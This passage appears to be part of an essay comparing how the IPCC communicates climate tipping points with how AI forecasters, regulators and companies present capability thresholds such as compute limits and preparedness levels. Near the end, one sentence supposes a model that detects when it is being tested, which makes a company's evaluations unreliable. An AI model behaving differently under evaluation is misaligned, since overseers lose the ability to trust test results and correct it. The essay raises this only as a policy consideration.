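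The 2021 report also states with high confidence that strongly increased Antarctic melting and forest dieback "cannot be ruled out". The confidence applies only to the claim that these events are possible, but a hurried reader might take it to mean they will probably happen. Lam and Majszak point out that researchers have hardly discussed how useful the IPCC's scales are for tipping points.

### Outcomes outside the likely range

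A government that plans only for likely outcomes may be unprepared for the worst ones. The IPCC's 2021 report therefore also covered "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes. According to the glossary definition reproduced in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), such outcomes deserve attention because very large consequences can make them a serious risk even when they are not the most likely.

For very high emissions, the IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists do not understand some of the ways ice sheets break up. A town building a promenade can plan for the likely range, but the designers of a nuclear power station on the same coast also need to consider the 2-metre rise.

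The glossary's definition covered low-probability outcomes and outcomes whose probability was not well known. Stocker and colleagues report that this caused confusion and that the Paris workshop recommended separate definitions. The difference matters when deciding how much to spend on protection. A 1% probability based on good evidence may justify a modest expense. If nobody knows whether the probability is 1% or 30%, there is a stronger case for research and for precautions that can be strengthened later.

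### The advice from the Paris workshop

The workshop also included communication sessions run by Sue Escott, a media professional. She suggested describing an event in three steps: what it is and why it matters, what scientists know and don't know, and what people can do about it. For permafrost, a speaker could start by comparing the carbon in the frozen ground with the amount now in the atmosphere.

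Escott also argued that small changes in wording affect what people conclude. A "very small chance" suggests that something might happen, while a "low likelihood" suggests that it probably won't. Escott advised scientists to talk less about thresholds, which confuse people, and more about timescales, because "abrupt" sounds like hours or days. Playing down uncertainty can damage trust in the long run, but policymakers find deep uncertainty very hard to deal with and may do nothing. Escott therefore recommended linking each unknown to something people can do, and saying when scientists expect to know more.

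This practical advice is based largely on experience, and parts of it conflict. Escott wanted scientists to be open about uncertainty but also to appear united, which is hard when they disagree about whether a threshold exists. The suggested solution was to present disagreement as a normal part of research into complex systems.

According to the final workshop report from the IPCC (2026), the communication sessions did not answer when these events might happen or how likely they are. A threshold forecast is meant to answer both questions. Better storytelling can't answer them, but a forecaster can give a partial answer with a probability for each level of warming.

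### How lay people respond to tipping points

Many communicators have assumed that people worry more about climate change once they learn that it could be abrupt. *Tipping points ahead?* (Formanski, Pein and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption in an online experiment in Germany, with 381 people randomly assigned to four groups.

One group read that continued emissions would cause a constant rise in temperature, and watched an animated graph of a straight line. A second group read that the climate would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, and watched a curve that grew steeper. A third group read only general facts about climate change, and a fourth read nothing.

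The message about thresholds made people think abrupt changes were more likely. On a seven-point scale, its readers rated the likelihood at 5.57 on average, compared with 4.81 for those who had read about a constant rise. But they were no more worried. The average risk ratings of the four groups ranged only from 5.62 to 5.67, and a statistical test favoured no effect by about 80 to one. Readers of the message also felt no more helpless than the others, which counts against the fear that such warnings make people give up.

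The researchers also offered every participant a chance to win a €50 voucher and asked how much of it they would donate to an environmental organisation. People who had seen either graph offered about €7 more than those who had read nothing, and the shape of the graph made no difference. This result is weaker than the others because the researchers had not predicted it, and the two groups that saw graphs did not differ significantly from the group that read general facts.

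The participants were mostly young women who already considered climate change a serious threat, so there was little room for their concern to rise. The message also didn't mention a particular ice sheet or forest, a date or any uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows that the bare idea of a threshold has little effect on people who are already worried, but not how a sceptical audience would react to a specific forecast with a range.

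Other studies suggest that more vivid experiences have more effect. Formanski and colleagues report that the danger felt less remote to participants at a climate conference after they played a simulated negotiation about tipping points. In another experiment, people were more concerned about the climate after watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about an abrupt climate shift, but follow-up studies gave inconsistent results.

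### Why an uncertain threshold makes cooperation harder

Governments also have to act together, and uncertainty about a threshold can undermine cooperation even when everyone understands the danger. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could contribute chips to a common pool. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player 5 cents, but if the total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15.

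When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. If nine players contribute 15 chips each, the tenth gains by contributing the last 15, which cost €6 and prevent a €15 loss.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and cooperation collapsed. Within that range, each extra chip costs the buyer €1 and reduces the risk of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents including the payout. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would be better off if they all bought every chip they could, but no player gains by doing so alone. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make cooperation collapse.

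In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the threshold range. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow but almost never did when it was wide. Their model predicts a dividing line between these outcomes. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, a €1 chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, for example from 142 to 158.

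Unlike players in a laboratory, countries negotiate for decades and can punish one another through trade. Still, the result is discouraging for climate policy, because the threshold ranges for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets are about two degrees wide. The prospects for AI may be worse. Estimates of the compute a capability requires span many factors of ten, and the first company to cross the threshold may make a great deal of money, whereas nobody in Barrett and Dannenberg's game profited from the disaster.

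When a threshold is uncertain, governments can agree on a limit of their own and attach a penalty to exceeding it. They then know the consequence of exceeding the limit, even without knowing exactly where the threshold is. Scientists can't solve the problem by publishing a narrower range than the evidence supports.

### The case against tipping-point language

Some researchers would prefer to stop talking about tipping points. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that the word "point" implies a single level of warming that scientists could in principle discover. In some climate models, the Atlantic circulation collapses in one run but does not in another with the same emissions. If the real ocean behaves like this, there is no single temperature threshold for scientists to discover.

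Their second objection is that the phrase creates a sense of urgency without making people act. They cite social psychology research suggesting that people prepare for threats that seem near and fairly certain, and climate tipping points seem neither. Politicians tend to change policy after a visible crisis such as a flood or a heatwave, whereas an ice sheet's collapse is hard to recognise even as it happens. Kopp and colleagues therefore expect governments to prepare for rapid ice loss as part of the coastal planning that follows a severe flood. They also cite a survey in which the British public knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubts that society could respond effectively.

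The Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank that favours technological solutions, focuses on fatalism in its essay *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023). Many people believe that the planet is about to enter runaway warming, a belief the scientific literature does not support. If they also doubt that emissions can fall fast enough, they may conclude that there is no point in trying. The essay recommends describing climate change as a slope, on which every further bit of warming does more harm.

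The essay also criticises deadlines. One slogan's claim that the world has "only seven years" left implies that there is no reason to build nuclear plants or develop cleaner aircraft, because they would take longer. But a technology that removes the last emissions in 2050 is as valuable as one that removes easier emissions today. Lam and Majszak call this kind of alarm "deadline-ism" and say it is self-defeating. If the date passes and nothing visible has happened, people may also dismiss the next warning, even though the ice may already be past saving.

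Armstrong McKay, who defends the term, agreed in his interview with McKenzie that people sometimes make thresholds sound far more definite than they are, and that some scientists have added to the confusion. He still finds the concept useful because it conveys that a change can become locked in for generations. He thinks crossing one threshold is no reason to give up, because people can still avoid crossing the others.

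Timothy Lenton and his co-authors offered another defence in their 2008 paper, warning that smooth projections could give society a false sense of security. The slope metaphor has the same weakness, because someone who imagines a slope expects to be able to stop and walk back up, but an ice sheet would not regrow at the temperature at which it collapsed.

The evidence favours the critics on motivation, because there is little sign that the phrase "tipping point" makes people act, though Formanski and colleagues found no sign of fatalism either. The defenders have the better case on content, because people need some name for irreversible loss. A communicator can keep the idea without the false precision by naming the ice sheet, the temperature range and the time it would take to collapse.

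### Limits that governments choose

Kopp and colleagues explain that governments based their temperature goals, including the 1.5 °C goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement, largely on economic harm and the need to protect vulnerable countries, although concern about tipping probably contributed. People often mistake the 1.5 °C goal for a tipping point, which is understandable because 1.5 °C is also the 2022 assessment's central estimate of the tipping threshold for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. But those estimates could change without changing the goal, and nothing in the climate system has to happen at exactly 1.5 °C.

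The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶ FLOP, as did an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The tenfold difference reflects a choice about how many companies to regulate.

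A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is useful because a company can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Nobody claims that a model becomes dangerous at that point. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers had crossed the threshold before the law existed.

A company that trains a model with more than the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP acquires legal duties, whereas no country automatically has to do anything when warming exceeds the Paris goal of 1.5 °C. But the EU threshold goes out of date because it counts training compute rather than effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 needs only about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold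 and designate individual models that fall below it.

Both numbers work best when officials present them as policy decisions. If the public believes that models suddenly become dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP, every harmless model above that threshold will make the law look foolish, and people will wrongly assume that every model below it is safe.

### How AI forecasters and companies announce thresholds

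AI forecasts usually reach the public as a single year. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, has one in its title, although Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028. Even a median doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is.

The hypothetical AI forecast in the section on combining thresholds and trajectories shows how much is lost by reporting only the median. Its median date for the capability is 3.4 years away, but it also gives a 10% chance of arrival within 11 months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 6.4 years. If effective compute grows half as fast, all three times double. For a government deciding whether to prepare this year, the 10% chance of arrival within 11 months matters more than the median.

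The closest counterpart to an IPCC report is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The report treats it as plausible that AI progress through 2030 slows, continues at its present pace or speeds up sharply, for example because AI accelerates AI research. These paths resemble climate scenarios, but they depend partly on how the technology works, not only on what people decide to do. Climate scientists can leave the choice between emissions scenarios to governments. Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration is a factual question, so readers need the experts' probabilities for it, and "plausible" could describe a probability of 5% or 60%.

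Companies make the most urgent announcements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra was at this level, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level.

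"Cannot rule out" is a sensible reason for precautions, because a company shouldn't wait for proof that a model is dangerous before protecting it. But the phrase is poor information for outsiders because, like the IPCC's sentence about Antarctic melting, it doesn't indicate how likely the outcome is. Governments and hospitals had 25 days to prepare for the designation, and could not tell from the phrase whether OpenAI thought the possibility was remote or almost certain.

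The September announcement was more informative because OpenAI committed to a definite claim about its own threshold. Outsiders still have to rely on the company's definition and tests. Such a designation means that a model has passed the company's chosen threshold, and a company with a different threshold could classify the same model differently.

### What AI forecasters could adopt now

Forecasters could easily state likelihood and confidence separately. One might write that an automated coder is about as likely as not by mid-2028, with low confidence because experts dispute the shape of the trend. Another might give the same probability with medium confidence because several independent methods agree. At present both forecasts would appear as "2028". Forecasters should print the numerical range next to a phrase like "about as likely as not", since few readers will know the IPCC's definitions.

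Stating probability and confidence separately would also help when the evidence changes. If a company finds that its tests are unreliable because the model detects when it is being tested, it should lower its confidence but may have no reason to change the probability. The Atlantic case shows that authors should explain such a change and, where possible, keep a probability next to the confidence level.

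AI forecasters could also copy the IPCC's treatment of temperature projections. Suppose a model of AI progress gives a 90% range of 2027 to 2040 for some capability. If the forecasters think the model leaves out important uncertainties, they can publish that range as "likely" instead. Readers then know that the chance of a date outside it may be as high as one in three, rather than one in ten.

Forecasters should also give results for each scenario, as climate scientists do. They should describe the worst outcomes in a separate sentence, as the IPCC did with the 2-metre sea-level rise. An AI company could state what it expects a new model to be able to do, then describe the most dangerous ability its tests could not rule out, how likely it thinks the model is to have that ability, and which further test would show whether it does.

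### What depends on an assessment body and a slower pace

An AI company can publish a probability immediately, but it can't credibly rate its own evidence. A confidence level is a judgement about the quality of research, and the IPCC's levels come from a large group of scientists who mostly assess other people's work. If OpenAI attached high confidence to a finding that its own model was safe, outsiders would have good reason to discount that rating. An independent group with access to the model and the test results would have to assign the level.

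The *International AI Safety Report* could take on part of this work, because it already reviews evidence from many companies and countries. It would need agreed definitions of the capabilities, a mandate from governments to give probabilities for them, and access to unpublished results, since companies hold much of the relevant evidence internally.

The IPCC's timetable would be far too slow for AI. Eight years passed between its 2013 and 2021 statements on the Atlantic circulation. At the growth rate in Alexander's retrospective, effective compute would increase about 170 million-fold in that time. Even the 12 months between the first two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* would bring roughly an 11-fold increase. A probability for a given amount of effective compute would stay current longer than one for a given year, but new methods can make it out of date within months.

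Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, a process that is also too slow for a model that a company plans to release within weeks. A small standing panel could publish a short assessment in a few days, and the full report could review those assessments once a year. The panel would make more mistakes than the IPCC does, so it should date every statement and keep the old ones public.

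Escott recommended that experts agree on a few messages and repeat them for years before the next IPCC report, so that the public is ready for it. This works for Greenland because its threshold range has barely moved since 2016, but AI estimates can change faster. Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one in a single update, and a slogan based on the earlier figure would have misled people within months. AI communicators can instead repeat the same method, stating each time which capability they mean, how probable it is under each scenario, and what result would change their minds.
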